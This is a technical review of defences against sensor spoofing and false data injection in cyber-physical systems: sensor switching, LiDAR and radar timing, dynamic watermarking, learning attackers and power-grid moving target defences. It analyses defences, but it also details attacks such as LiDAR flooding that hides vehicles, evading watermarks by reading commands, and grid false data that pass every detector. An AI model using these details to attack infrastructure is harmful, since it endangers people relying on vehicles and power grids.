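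For each measurement, the microcontroller draws n secret random bits and spends one clock cycle on each. The sensor is on for half of each cycle and off for the other half, and the bit decides which comes first. The microcontroller then checks that the samples from the "off" halves are all at the known level and that those from the "on" halves agree with one another, since the temperature should not change during one measurement.

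To add ten degrees without raising an alarm, an attacker has to raise the voltage by the same amount in every "on" half and leave every "off" half alone. In each cycle the two orders are equally likely, so the attacker guesses right with probability ½. The bits are independent, so the chance of guessing all n is

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ⁿ

This is 1 in 16 for four bits, 1 in 256 for eight and about one in a million for twenty.

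#### When the formula holds

The bits have to be fair as well as secret. If a faulty generator produced a 1 90% of the time, an attacker who always guessed 1 would pass a twenty-bit check 12% of the time.

The measured quantity also has to stay constant for the whole measurement. Sound varies, so a microphone's "on" samples differ even without an attack, and the second check no longer works. An attacker who changes only k samples then escapes detection with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or ½ for a single sample. Zhang suggests filtering out isolated spikes, arguing that a listener can still understand speech despite an occasional chirp. An attacker who wants to insert a whole sentence has to alter many samples, and is again very unlikely to escape detection.

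Real sensors are noisy, so both checks need some tolerance, and a false voltage smaller than that tolerance will pass regardless of the bits. The designer should work out how large an error in the final reading this allows.

The most questionable assumption is that the attacker cannot tell whether the sensor is on. Zhang assumes the attacker knows the voltage levels and can time a false signal perfectly, and argues that the fast attacker who beat PyCRA would fail here. That is true as long as the attacker cannot detect the switching. But electronics leak radio waves. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 publications on electromagnetic attacks and defences, reports that attackers commonly use such leaks to learn a device's timing, although they often have to be close to it.

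An attacker who could detect the first half of a cycle would know what the second half would be, and could alter every "on" half that came second without altering an "off" half. With a constant temperature the attack would still fail, because the altered and unaltered "on" samples would disagree, but with sound it could succeed. An attacker who could also react within the first half would defeat the method entirely. In Zhang's temperature experiment each half lasted 25 milliseconds, which is a long time for electronics.

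Finally, the method detects a false signal only if it enters after the part that switches off. A flame held to a thermometer, or a false light shone at an optical sensor, affects the output only while the sensor is on, so it vanishes during the "off" halves just as a genuine signal would. Zhang found a similar problem with the microphone, where switching the amplifier instead of the microphone would have hidden any signal injected before the amplifier. Zhang presents the method as covering more types of sensor than PyCRA, which is right for signals injected into wiring, but PyCRA is the relevant check for a false echo or beam of light.

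This matters for the thermocouple at the turbine outlet, which generates its own voltage and cannot be turned off. For such sensors, Zhang proposes a switch that connects the converter alternately to the sensor and to a reference voltage. The switch has to be within a few millimetres of the sensor, because a longer wire between them could pick up a false signal that would not appear in the "off" samples. At a turbine outlet, the switch would therefore have to withstand the heat.

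#### The experiments

Zhang tested a microphone and a temperature sensor, taking 100 measurements in each condition. Without the defence, a radio signal raised the temperature reading from 24.9 to 37.9 degrees. With the defence, the microcontroller flagged every measurement on both sensors in which the attacker transmitted continuously, and it raised no false alarms.

Continuous transmission is easy to detect because it disturbs every "off" half. Zhang only simulated an attacker who guesses the bits, by tossing a coin for each cycle and splicing together recordings made with and without the attack. The checks caught 93 of 100 such attempts, close to the 93.75% that the formula predicts for four bits. The experiments show that a wrong guess is visible in the samples, but they used the same four bits, 1100, every time, so they don't show that the bits would stay secret in a working device.

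Zhang recommends using many more bits where the hardware allows, such as 128. At the clock rates in the experiments, 128 bits would take 6.4 seconds for the temperature sensor and 3.2 milliseconds for the microphone. Room temperature is steady enough over 6.4 seconds, but a 1,000 Hz tone goes through three full cycles in 3.2 milliseconds, so the microphone cannot have the full guarantee.

A short secret can still work if someone acts on the alarms. With an eight-bit secret, an attacker sets off 255 alarms on average before one false measurement gets through. Zhang proposes that the microcontroller reject an apparently clean measurement that follows a run of bad ones.

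The measurements stayed surprisingly accurate with the sensor off half the time. Zhang reconstructed a tone from the microphone's "on" samples, and the result had a correlation above 0.99 with an ordinary recording and about the same level of noise. This worked because the microphone switched 40 times during each cycle of the tone. A sensor that cannot switch much faster than the quantity it measures changes would lose more accuracy.

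#### Electromagnetic defences in 2026

Research on defences is well behind research on attacks. Jiang and colleagues count more than 70 attack papers between 2013 and 2025, most of which mention defences only briefly and without testing them. They use secret power switching as an example of authentication, and their ratings of that category are inconsistent, with "high" robustness in their summary table and "moderate" in the text. By their own definitions "moderate" seems right, because it means that an attacker needs more knowledge and finer control, whereas "high" means that the defence removes the opening altogether. (Zhang is one of the review's authors.)

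A system can also randomise when the converter samples the wire. An attacker who cannot predict the sampling times may still disrupt the readings but will struggle to set them to chosen values. Researchers used to rate this defence as highly robust. Jiang and colleagues lower that rating to moderate, citing recent work in which attackers synchronised their signals with a pseudo-random pattern. They found little experimental evidence for or against the defence.

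### Random timing in radar

Shoukry and colleagues suggested radar as another use for PyCRA, but did not test it. The speed of light sets a limit there that better hardware cannot overcome. A radar that sends pulses works out the distance r to an object from the time an echo takes to return, 2r/c, where c is the speed of light. A pulse takes d/c to reach an attacker at distance d, and the attacker's reply takes as long to travel back. To fake an object at distance r, the attacker therefore has this long to respond:

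2r/c − 2d/c = 2(r − d)/c

To create a phantom 30 metres behind itself, the attacker must wait 200 nanoseconds after receiving a pulse before sending the fake echo. To create one in front of itself, it must transmit before the pulse arrives, so it has to predict when the pulse will come. If the radar skips pulses at random, the attacker will sometimes send an echo of a pulse the radar never sent. If the radar shifts the pulses at random, the phantom jumps about, by 15 metres for every 100 nanoseconds of error in the attacker's prediction.

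Random timing protects much less against phantoms behind the attacker. An attacker with fast enough equipment can repeat each pulse after a delay and send nothing when the radar skips one. Ultrasonic sensors are more vulnerable because sound travels slowly. An attacker faking an object one metre further away has nearly 6 milliseconds to respond.

### Random timing and coded pulses in LiDAR

LiDAR works in the same way with laser light, and builds a picture of its surroundings from thousands of measured points. The first spoofing attack, in 2015, repeated the sensor's own pulses and so could not create an object closer than the attacker. Later attackers learned the order and timing of the scan, which let them predict when each pulse would come and create closer objects.

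Nearly all of that work used a single older model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models, including newer ones with two relevant features. Timing randomisation varies the intervals between pulses. Pulse fingerprinting marks the sensor's pulses so that it can recognise its own echoes, and was introduced by manufacturers to prevent interference between nearby LiDARs. Both features defeated attacks that depended on predicting the scan. With better equipment, the team could make the VLP-16 register more than 6,000 false points in a shape of their choice, compared with about 200 in earlier work, but they could not do this on any of the other eight models.

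These defences did not stop attacks that make real objects disappear. Sato and colleagues developed one that needs no knowledge of the scan, because it fires pulses at the sensor so rapidly that the exact timing of the genuine pulses hardly matters. It could remove more than 5,000 points from an area ten metres square, enough to hide five cars. Hiding a car may require much less control than faking one, since the attacker only has to spoil the genuine points, wherever the false ones land.

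Fingerprinting resisted the flood better than random timing did. The 2025 follow-up by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, explains why and how the team overcame fingerprinting. Manufacturers do not publish the details, but the fingerprint appears to be the gap between two consecutive pulses. A rapid stream of false pulses will sometimes contain the right gap by accident. If the sensor accepts gaps within w of the correct one, and the false pulses are P apart, the chance of an accidental match is roughly 2w/P, so it doubles when the attacker fires twice as fast.

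The new attack used partial knowledge of the scan to fire much faster at key moments. It removed at least 96% of the points within the targeted area on all three commercial LiDARs tested, including under fingerprinting. The team also attacked from the roadside, tracking a car from 110 metres away as it drove at 60 kilometres an hour. The new attack succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. The older flood, against a LiDAR without this protection, succeeded at least 96% of the time down to 20 metres, the car's braking distance at that speed. In a separate test, a vehicle running Autoware driving software failed to detect an SUV-sized object and crashed into a mock parked car.

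Even so, the researchers who ran the 2023 tests recommended both features for all future autonomous vehicles, calling them "a highly cost-effective measure", according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*. That seems reasonable, since the features prevent an attacker from placing a convincing phantom in the road.

A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but it would need more pulses. Twice as many pulses would double the laser power reaching anyone who looked at the sensor, and the manufacturer has to keep that power safe for human eyes. Weaker pulses would keep the total power down but shorten the LiDAR's range.

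## Hiding a random signal in the control commands

Many sensors send out no signal, and some, such as thermocouples, have no power supply to switch. But these sensors often measure a controlled plant, so the controller can test them by changing a command slightly and checking whether the readings respond. If a heater gets a little more power and the thermometer readings don't respond, they probably aren't coming from that heater. Watermarking runs this test continuously, using small random changes that only the controller knows.

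Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010, is a well-known example of the replay attacks that a watermark can expose. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack, then replayed them in a loop while the centrifuges spun fast enough to tear themselves apart. Satchidanandan and Kumar credit the first use of a watermark against replay to Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, whose work on it dates from 2009.

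### Why a recording looks genuine

Mo and Sinopoli started from a plant with a Kalman filter, which uses a model of the plant to predict the next reading and then corrects itself when that reading arrives. For a single quantity, the two steps are:

predict: p(t+1) = a x̂(t) + b u(t)

correct: x̂(t+1) = p(t+1) + K[y(t+1) − p(t+1)]

Here x̂ is the filter's estimate of the plant's state, u the command and y the reading, while a and b describe how the plant responds. The gain K is close to 1 if the sensor is precise and close to 0 if it is noisy. If the filter predicts 610 degrees, the sensor reads 620 and K is 0.4, the new estimate is 614. The term in square brackets is the residual, which is the input to a chi-squared detector like the one in PyCRA.

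This detector is almost useless against replay. A plant in steady operation produces readings with the same average, spread and step-to-step pattern from hour to hour, so the filter's predictions fit an old recording as well as they fit live data. The attacker needs a long enough recording but no model of the plant.

In some plants, a replay attack can be detected without a watermark. Satchidanandan and Kumar report Mo and Sinopoli's condition for this, which depends on whether the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC) is stable. A and B describe the plant, C the sensors, K the filter's gain and L the feedback rule. If the matrix is stable, any mismatch between the filter's state and the start of the recording soon fades, and the replay goes undetected. If it is unstable, the mismatch grows until it triggers the detector.

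### What the watermark does to a replay

The controller adds a random number e(t) to each command, drawn afresh from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero. The plant then follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b(u(t) + e(t)) + w(t)

where x is the true state and w is random noise. To keep the example simple, suppose that the sensor measures x exactly, so K is 1, and that u depends only on the latest reading. If z is the reading that reaches the controller, the residual is

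r(t+1) = z(t+1) − a z(t) − b(u(t) + e(t))

With honest readings this is just the noise, w(t). Under a replay with delay τ, the controller receives old readings and so repeats its old commands, which cancel. The watermarks do not cancel, because the recording contains the old one and the detector subtracts the new one:

r(t+1) = w(t−τ) + b e(t−τ) − b e(t)

Under replay, the residual variance rises from σ_w² to σ_w² + 2b²σ_e², because the variances of independent terms add. Here σ_w² is the variance of the noise and σ_e² is the variance of the watermark. If b = 1, σ_w² = 1 and σ_e² = 0.25, the residual variance is 1 in normal operation and 1.5 under replay.

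*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues, 2022) gives the general result for a chi-squared detector. With m sensors and a window of T readings, the expected score is mT in normal operation. Replay adds 2T·trace(CᵀS⁻¹CM), where S is the normal covariance of the residuals and M measures how the watermark builds up in the filter's predictions. In the example, the expected score over 200 readings is 200 in normal operation and 300 under replay.

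The watermark also disturbs the plant. Without feedback, the variance of the state is

(σ_w² + b²σ_e²)/(1 − a²)

which rises from 5.26 to 6.58, or 25%. Feedback of the form u = fx replaces a with a + bf in the denominator, which makes both variances smaller but leaves the 25% unchanged. In terms of standard deviation, the plant's typical swings grow by about 12%.

### Two tests for an attacker who knows the plant

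Satchidanandan and Kumar study a much stronger attacker than one that replays old readings. Their malicious sensor measures the true state, has the plant model and the control rule, and can report any value. Without a watermark, it can report readings from a simulated plant, with noise from its own random number generator. It can compute every command for the simulation because the commands depend only on readings it supplied. The controller cannot detect the attack because it cannot distinguish the simulated noise from real noise.

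Their method, dynamic watermarking, adds the secret signal and checks two long-run averages:

Test 1: the average of [z(t+1) − a z(t) − b u(t) − b e(t)]² should equal σ_w²

Test 2: the average of [z(t+1) − a z(t) − b u(t)]² should equal σ_w² + b²σ_e²

Test 1 subtracts the watermark and checks that only noise remains, while Test 2 leaves the watermark in and checks that the total matches its expected value. The table gives both averages for the worked example.

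| What the sensor reports | Test 1 (should be 1) | Test 2 (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 1 | 1.25 |
| An old recording | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| A simulated plant with invented noise of variance 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| A simulated plant that includes a guess at the watermark | 1 | 0.85 |

A replay passes Test 2 because the recording contains a watermark of the right size, although it is the wrong watermark. Only Test 2 catches the attack in the last row. In that attack, the sensor can calculate how far the true state moved beyond what the model and the normal command explain, which is e + w. It can't separate the two, but on average a fifth of the sum is watermark (0.25/1.25). So it adds a fifth of the sum to its simulated plant, along with artificial noise of variance 0.8, and passes Test 1 exactly.

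Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that no attack passes both tests while doing lasting harm. Let v be the distortion, meaning whatever the sensor has added to the genuine noise:

v(t+1) = z(t+1) − a z(t) − b u(t) − b e(t) − w(t)

If the readings pass both tests, then

lim (1/T) Σ v(t)² = 0 as T → ∞

Test 1 implies that the average of (v + w)² equals the average of w², so the distortion v can be non-zero only if it cancels part of the noise w. Subtracting Test 1 from Test 2 shows that v is uncorrelated with the watermark. The sensor measures only the sum of the watermark and the noise, so any distortion correlated with the noise would also be correlated with the watermark. Therefore v is uncorrelated with both, and its average square must be zero.

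The theorem assumes a linear plant whose model the controller knows exactly, Gaussian noise of known variance, and an honest actuator (the valve, motor or heater that carries out the command). Satchidanandan and Kumar extend it to plants with several inputs and outputs and to noisy measurements. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) drops the assumption of honest actuators, which makes the watermark harder to design.

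### What a long-run average can miss

Porter, Hespanhol and colleagues (2019) state in *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* that guarantees on long-run average distortion do not cover attacks of finite length. For example, an attacker who falsifies readings for an hour and then stops adds zero distortion to the long-run average, even if that hour was enough to wreck a turbine.

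How much the theorem guarantees also depends on the plant's own stability. The gap between the reported and the true state, d, follows d(t+1) = a d(t) + v(t+1). If a is 0.9, a single false step of size 1 fades, and Satchidanandan and Kumar show that for stable plants the average squared gap also goes to zero. If a is 1.1, the same step grows to 117 after 50 readings, even though its contribution to the average of v² is still negligible. The theorem therefore guarantees much less than it first appears to for an aircraft or a reactor that needs constant correction to stay stable.

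A practical detector has to use a finite window. With 200 readings per window and an alarm threshold of 1.25 on Test 1, the detector in the worked example raises a false alarm in about 1% of windows and misses about 4% of replays.

Some attacks, such as zero-dynamics attacks, leave no trace in the sensor readings, however long the window is. In these, an attacker who also controls the actuators drives the plant without affecting the readings. Porter and colleagues note that dynamic watermarking cannot detect this, while changing the plant itself, which the next section covers, sometimes can.

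### How strong to make the watermark

A stronger watermark exposes a replay sooner but disturbs the plant more. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) points out that replay makes the residual correlate with the current watermark. Testing for this correlation is more sensitive than Test 1. The average of r(t+1)e(t) is zero for honest readings and −bσ_e² under replay, because the detector subtracts a watermark that the replayed readings don't contain. The next table gives the approximate number of readings each check needs in the worked example for a 1% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate.

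| Watermark variance | Rise in state variance | Residual variance under replay | Readings needed, Test 1 | Readings needed, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 6% | 1.125 | 2,300 | 270 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 1.5 | 190 | 80 |
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 30 | 30 |

Cutting the watermark from 0.25 to 0.0625 makes Test 1 twelve times slower but the correlation check only about three and a half times slower. A designer who wants a weak watermark should therefore test the correlation directly. At one reading a second, the weakest watermark in the table would take four and a half minutes to reveal a replay, which is fast enough for a slow chemical process but not for a centrifuge.

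With several actuators, the designer also has to decide how to share out the watermark. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, turn this into an optimisation:

maximise trace(UP) subject to trace(UX) ≤ δ

U is the covariance matrix of the watermark, P measures how visible each part of it is in the readings, X measures how much each part reduces control performance, and δ is the largest loss the operator will accept. Both expressions are linear in U, so the best choice is to put the whole watermark in the direction with the highest ratio of visibility to performance loss, and to make it strong enough that the loss reaches δ. In practice, the controller draws one random number at each step and sends it to all the actuators in fixed proportions.

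A watermark confined to one direction is efficient and works well against replay, but it gives up some protection against cleverer attacks. The theorem that Porter and colleagues build on requires a watermark that varies independently in every direction (a full-rank covariance). Without that, an attacker who knows the plant might be able to falsify the parts of the readings that the watermark doesn't affect. An operator worried about attacks other than replay should accept a less efficient watermark that excites every input.

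Goyal and colleagues try to reduce the watermark's effect on control performance by designing the controller and the watermark together, since a controller tuned for a plant without the added signal may handle that signal badly. The joint problem has no efficient exact solution, so they alternate between two easier problems and accept a local optimum. They demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical system with three tanks.

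#### Learning the plant while protecting it

All of these designs need an accurate model of the plant, which may be hard to obtain and may go out of date. Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the model from the plant's commands and readings as it runs, and keep recalculating the watermark and the detector. These aims conflict, because the best watermark moves the plant in only one direction, while learning the whole model requires movement in all directions. They let the watermark narrow slowly, so that the early, more varied signals carry enough information to learn the model. They prove that both the estimated model and the watermark converge to the correct values, and they test the method in simulation, including on an industrial process.

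An earlier version, *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018), explicitly assumes that no attack occurs during the learning phase. An attacker who was already feeding in false readings could teach the detector a false model of the plant, making those readings look normal.

The watermark's strength can also change over time. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to set the watermark's variance in the controllers of industrial machine tools. According to *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), DynaMark chooses this variance based on the machine's operating condition and the detector's current confidence that an attack is under way. A machine could then run with a weak watermark most of the time and a stronger one when an attack seems more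 likely.

### Watermarks for moving vehicles and cameras

The tests so far assume that the plant always responds in the same way, but a car's response to the steering wheel changes with speed. Suppose the car's residuals normally have variance 1 in town and 4 on a motorway. A threshold set in town would cause constant false alarms on the motorway, and one set on the motorway would miss a replay in town that raised the variance from 1 to 1.5.

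Porter and colleagues solve this by rescaling the residuals. At each step, their detector divides the residual by the size expected under the current model and noise, so that normal residuals always have the same spread. It then examines the residuals and watermarks together over a sliding window. If the readings are genuine, the residuals should have the expected variance and no correlation with the watermark after accounting for the time it takes to reach the sensor. The detector combines both checks into a single likelihood score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

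Porter and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle whose model changed over time, against what they call a generalised replay attack. The attacker scales the genuine measurement by a chosen factor and adds the output of a false plant driven by the attacker's own noise. If the factor removes the genuine measurement and the noise is suitable, the result is an ordinary replay. The method detected these attacks in the simulation, and they also proved that it detects any that persist indefinitely. They assumed the attacker could change only the measurements, which suits a vehicle that computes its own steering but relies on position data from outside.

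Watermarking is also difficult with cameras, because no simple formula predicts the next image from a steering command. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* uses a neural network instead. One part of the network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another learns how commands change that list. The detector then checks whether the compressed images respond to the watermark. The guarantees for linear plants do not automatically apply, since errors in the learned model add to the residual and could hide a weak watermark.

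### Attackers who read the commands

*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, by Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, re-examines the security of Mo and Sinopoli's scheme. The success of any scheme of this type depends heavily on which signals the attacker can read. Knowing the plant model is not enough to beat the two tests, as the theorem shows, but reading the commands can be.

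An attacker on the network who sees the full command, u + e, can feed it into a simulated plant. The simulated readings then contain the correct watermark and pass both tests. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) concludes that watermarking fails against any attacker with access to the control signal, and that one who also knew the plant perfectly would be "omniscient and undetectable".

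One way to hide the watermark from an eavesdropper is to keep it off the network. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's design, the actuator draws the random number, adds it to the command u it receives, and runs the tests. An eavesdropper on the line from controller to actuator would see only u. The actuator needs a processor and a source of randomness to do this. An attacker who can measure what the actuator does, for example with a current probe on a motor, would still recover the watermark.

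Another approach is to deny the attacker an accurate model of the system. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues discuss watermarking alongside a moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the system's dynamics.

### Attackers who learn the plant

Khojasteh and colleagues study an attacker who reads both the commands and the true readings but doesn't know the plant's response, a. The attack has two phases. For L readings the attacker only listens, and estimates a by least squares, which means choosing the value that best fits the observed data. The attacker then takes over, sends harmful commands to the plant, and feeds the controller readings from a simulated plant with the estimate â in place of a. The residual becomes

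r(t+1) = w′(t) + (â − a)z(t)

where w′ is invented noise. Any watermark has dropped out, and only the attacker's error in estimating a can reveal the attack.

The defender in the paper accepts an average squared residual within δ of its normal value. For a very long test, the attacker's chance of passing is at least

1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2)

where 1/β is the average square of the false readings. With δβ = 0.1, listening for 100 readings guarantees a success rate of at least 98%.

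They also simulated the attack 500 times on a plant with a = 1, noise variance 1 and δ = 0.1, using up to 800 readings and no watermark. An attacker who had listened for 8 readings did better than one who replayed a recording of 20. An attacker who had listened for 400 readings became nearly certain to succeed as the test grew longer.

In the worked example, after an attacker has listened to only 60 readings, their estimate of a would typically be off by about 0.05. This error raises the residual variance by only a sixtieth, so Test 1 would need more than 100,000 readings to detect this attacker. But the error also makes the residual correlate with the previous reading, which never happens with genuine data. Testing for that correlation would expose the same attacker in about 1,000 readings. A defender who expects a learning attacker should add this check, although it requires a model considerably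 more accurate than the attacker's.

#### Making the plant harder to learn

Khojasteh and colleagues propose adding a signal to the commands for another reason, to slow the attacker's learning. In their simulation, the controller added random noise with a variance of 9 or 16 to a plant whose own noise had a variance of 1. For any given listening time, the attacker succeeded less often with the added signal, and least often with the stronger one. However, signals of that size greatly disturb the plant, raising the variance of its state from 1 to 10 or 17.

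They also warn that a strong random signal can help the attacker, because larger movements reveal more about how the plant responds. In the worked example, the attacker needs to listen to 76 readings to reach an error of 0.05 without the watermark, but only 61 with it. Their formal guarantee covers only signals that reduce the predictable part of the plant's motion on average, such as one that partly cancels the next expected movement. Independent random noise increases the predictable part, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the noise used in the simulation. The evidence that random noise protects against learning is therefore weaker than the simulation suggests.

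#### When the defender is learning too

The defender may also lack a model of the plant. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider a controller that has learned by trial and reward which actions work well in each state, but not how the plant moves. It has only an estimate Q of the total future reward from each action, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

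Their detector compares expectation with outcome. After each step it takes the reward the controller had expected, then subtracts the reward received and the discounted value of the next reported state. It averages this difference separately for each combination of state and action. If the largest average exceeds (1 + γ)ε, where ε is an upper limit on the error in Q, it declares an attack. This works without false alarms, given enough data, if

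Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Φ is the smallest shift in these averages that the attacker's imperfect model causes. The defender must understand the plant's rewards better than the attacker understands its movements. If the attacker is active only a tenth of the time, the shift is a tenth as large, so the defender's error must be ten times smaller.

Rani and Franceschetti prove that the learning time the defender needs grows in proportion to the time the attacker has spent listening, and that no detector can improve on this proportionality. An operator with years of experience of a plant starts with an advantage, but if an intruder listens for ten times as long, the operator needs ten times as much learning. The learning time also rises steeply with γ, through the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. This factor is about 9 for γ = 0.4, the value in their simulation, and about 3,600 for γ = 0.9, which suits a controller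 that plans further ahead.

The small simulation modelled a walker on a line of 11 positions who tries to stay near the middle but often overshoots. With 5,000 steps of training for the defender and 1,000 for the attacker, the detector distinguished an attack from normal operation. Across many combinations of training times, with 1,000 trials each, the boundary between success and failure was a straight line, consistent with the theory. The controller used no watermark. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous quantities, such as temperature and pressure, to future work.

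## Changing a power grid's settings to expose false measurements

A moving target defence changes the plant itself, whereas a watermark tests a plant whose behaviour stays the same, so an attacker who has learned that behaviour can keep relying on that knowledge. Most research on moving target defences for power grids is about exposing false data sent to the grid's state estimator.

### How false data can fit the grid's model

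A control room works out how power is flowing from meters on the grid's lines and at its buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. The state x is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus except a reference bus. In the simplified model that most of this research uses, the flow along a line equals the difference between the angles at its ends divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. The readings are then

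z = Hx + e

where e is noise and the matrix H depends only on the grid's layout and reactances. There are more meters than angles, so the readings can contradict one another. The estimator finds the angles x̂ that fit them best, and a detector raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold. A single faulty meter usually disagrees with its neighbours and triggers the alarm.

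This test fails against an attacker who knows H, as Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009. The attacker chooses an error c to plant in the estimated angles and adds a = Hc to the readings. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, set out the proof, which comes down to one line:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

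The estimate moves by exactly c and the residual stays the same, because the false readings are as consistent with one another as the true ones were. With m meters and n angles, an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters can always construct such readings.

A neural network may still flag the readings as unusual, but Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can adjust the false data to evade the network while keeping them in the form Hc. Their remedy is to pad the network's input at random, while other designs repeatedly replace the network with a newly trained one. Changing H instead means that false data built from the old H may no longer have the form Hc.

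### What a change of reactance reveals

Some transmission lines carry devices, known as D-FACTS, that can raise or lower the line's reactance, typically by up to 20 to 50%. Utilities install them to steer power flows. If the operator uses them to change H to H′, and the attacker still adds Hc, the readings become z = H′x + e + Hc. With equally noisy meters, the estimator removes everything that fits H′ by applying the projection P′ = H′(H′ᵀH′)⁻¹H′ᵀ. The genuine part H′x disappears completely, which leaves the residual

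(I − P′)e + (I − P′)Hc

The first term is ordinary noise and the second is the trace of the attack. That trace is zero only if Hc = H′c′ for some c′, meaning that some set of angles would produce the same false readings under the new settings. The column space of a matrix is the set of readings it can produce without noise. False data in the column space of H therefore leave a trace unless they also lie in the column space of H′.

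Suppose two lines run side by side between two buses, with reactances of 1 and 0.5 and a meter on each. If the angle difference is x, the meters read x and 2x, so H = (1, 2), and the attacker adds c(1, 2). The operator lowers the second reactance to about 0.45, which makes H′ = (1, 2.2). The multiple of H′ that best fits the false data is

c(1×1 + 2×2.2)/(1² + 2.2²) = 0.925c

This accounts for c(0.925, 2.034) and leaves a residual of c(0.075, −0.034), whose length is 0.083c. The attack has length 2.236c, so only 3.7% of its length appears in the residual. The rest still corrupts the estimate, shifting it by 0.925c.

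A trace this small is easily lost in noise. If x is 1, c is 0.2 and each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the residual from the attack is 0.017. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would catch the attack only about 13% of the time. Averaging 19 readings would raise this to 95%, provided the attacker kept the false data constant. Halving the second reactance, so that H′ = (1, 4), would let the detector catch 99.8% of such attacks from a single reading. But if both reactances were lowered in the same proportion, the detector would flag attacks no more often than it raises false alarms, because (1.1, 2.2) is a multiple of (1, 2).

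The 3.7% is the sine of 2.1 degrees, the angle between (1, 2) and (1, 2.2). The same rule holds for larger grids. Xu, Jaimoukh and Teng (2021) proved in *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* that if θ is the smallest angle between the two column spaces, the least visible attack of length a leaves a residual of a sin θ, with lengths measured relative to the noise. They also proved that sufficiently small attacks go undetected whatever the operator does, because a residual cannot be longer than the attack that caused it.

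### Random changes and optimised ones

The earliest designs changed the reactances by random amounts. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that these designs could not guarantee any detection rate, and that their designers had not measured how the changes affected the grid's operation.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) shows, on a grid with four buses and four lines, that a change in settings can expose one attack and miss another. Changing the setting of line 1 or line 2 by 20% exposed only the first of two attacks, and changing line 3 or line 4 exposed only the second. The paper's method therefore searches for the cheapest settings that keep the column spaces of the old and new measurement matrices at least a chosen angle apart.

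They tested it in simulation on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid, with devices on six of its 20 lines. Each of 1,000 attacks falsified angles at random across the grid and changed the readings by about 8% in total. With the column spaces 0.44 radians apart, 97% of these attacks had a detection probability above 0.95, at a false alarm rate of 0.05%. Of 500 random changes to the settings, fewer than 10% gave at least 90% of attacks a detection probability of 0.9 or more. The comparison favours the optimised settings, because the random settings had to stay within 2% of the optimum.

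Changing the settings to detect more attacks raises generating costs, because the grid was already running on its cheapest settings. For an evening hour with demand from New York State, increasing the share of attacks that had a 0.9 probability of being caught from 80% to 90% raised the extra generating cost from 0.96% to 2.31%. The extra cost was highest when demand was high and lines were close to their limits. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare it to an insurance premium, and cite earlier work in which an undetected attack raised generating costs by up to 28%. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) also finds that more effective changes generally cost more.

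Xu and colleagues made each random change large enough to expose as many kinds of attack as the grid's layout allows, which improves the chance of detection. The table gives the share of random attacks caught in their more realistic simulations, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Attack size as a multiple of noise | 14 buses, random | 14 buses, optimised | 57 buses, random | 57 buses, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
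| 5–7 | 8.6% | 18.1% | 10.3% | 30.3% |
| 10–15 | 27.5% | 63.1% | 23.7% | 55.9% |
| 20–25 | 60.6% | 94.5% | 50.6% | 81.6% |

Changing settings by random amounts is therefore a poor way to expose stale false data, but random selection helps keep the next settings unpredictable. An optimiser given the same demand and starting point tends to return the same answer, so an attacker with a copy of the optimiser could compute that answer too. Lakshminarayana and Yau rely on the attacker not knowing the latest H, which is a weaker secret than a fresh random number because the readings gradually reveal it.

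### False data that fit every setting

An attacker who knows where the devices are may not need to know their settings. If the false angles in c are equal at both ends of every adjustable line, they add no false flow to those lines, whatever the setting. The other lines do not change, so Hc = H′c.

In the grid that Lakshminarayana and Yau tested, buses 3, 7, 8 and 10 are not connected to any of the six adjustable lines. False data that shift the angle at bus 3 alone would therefore go undetected every time. Their 97% detection rate does not reflect this weakness because it was measured on random attacks spread over the whole grid, which almost never take this form.

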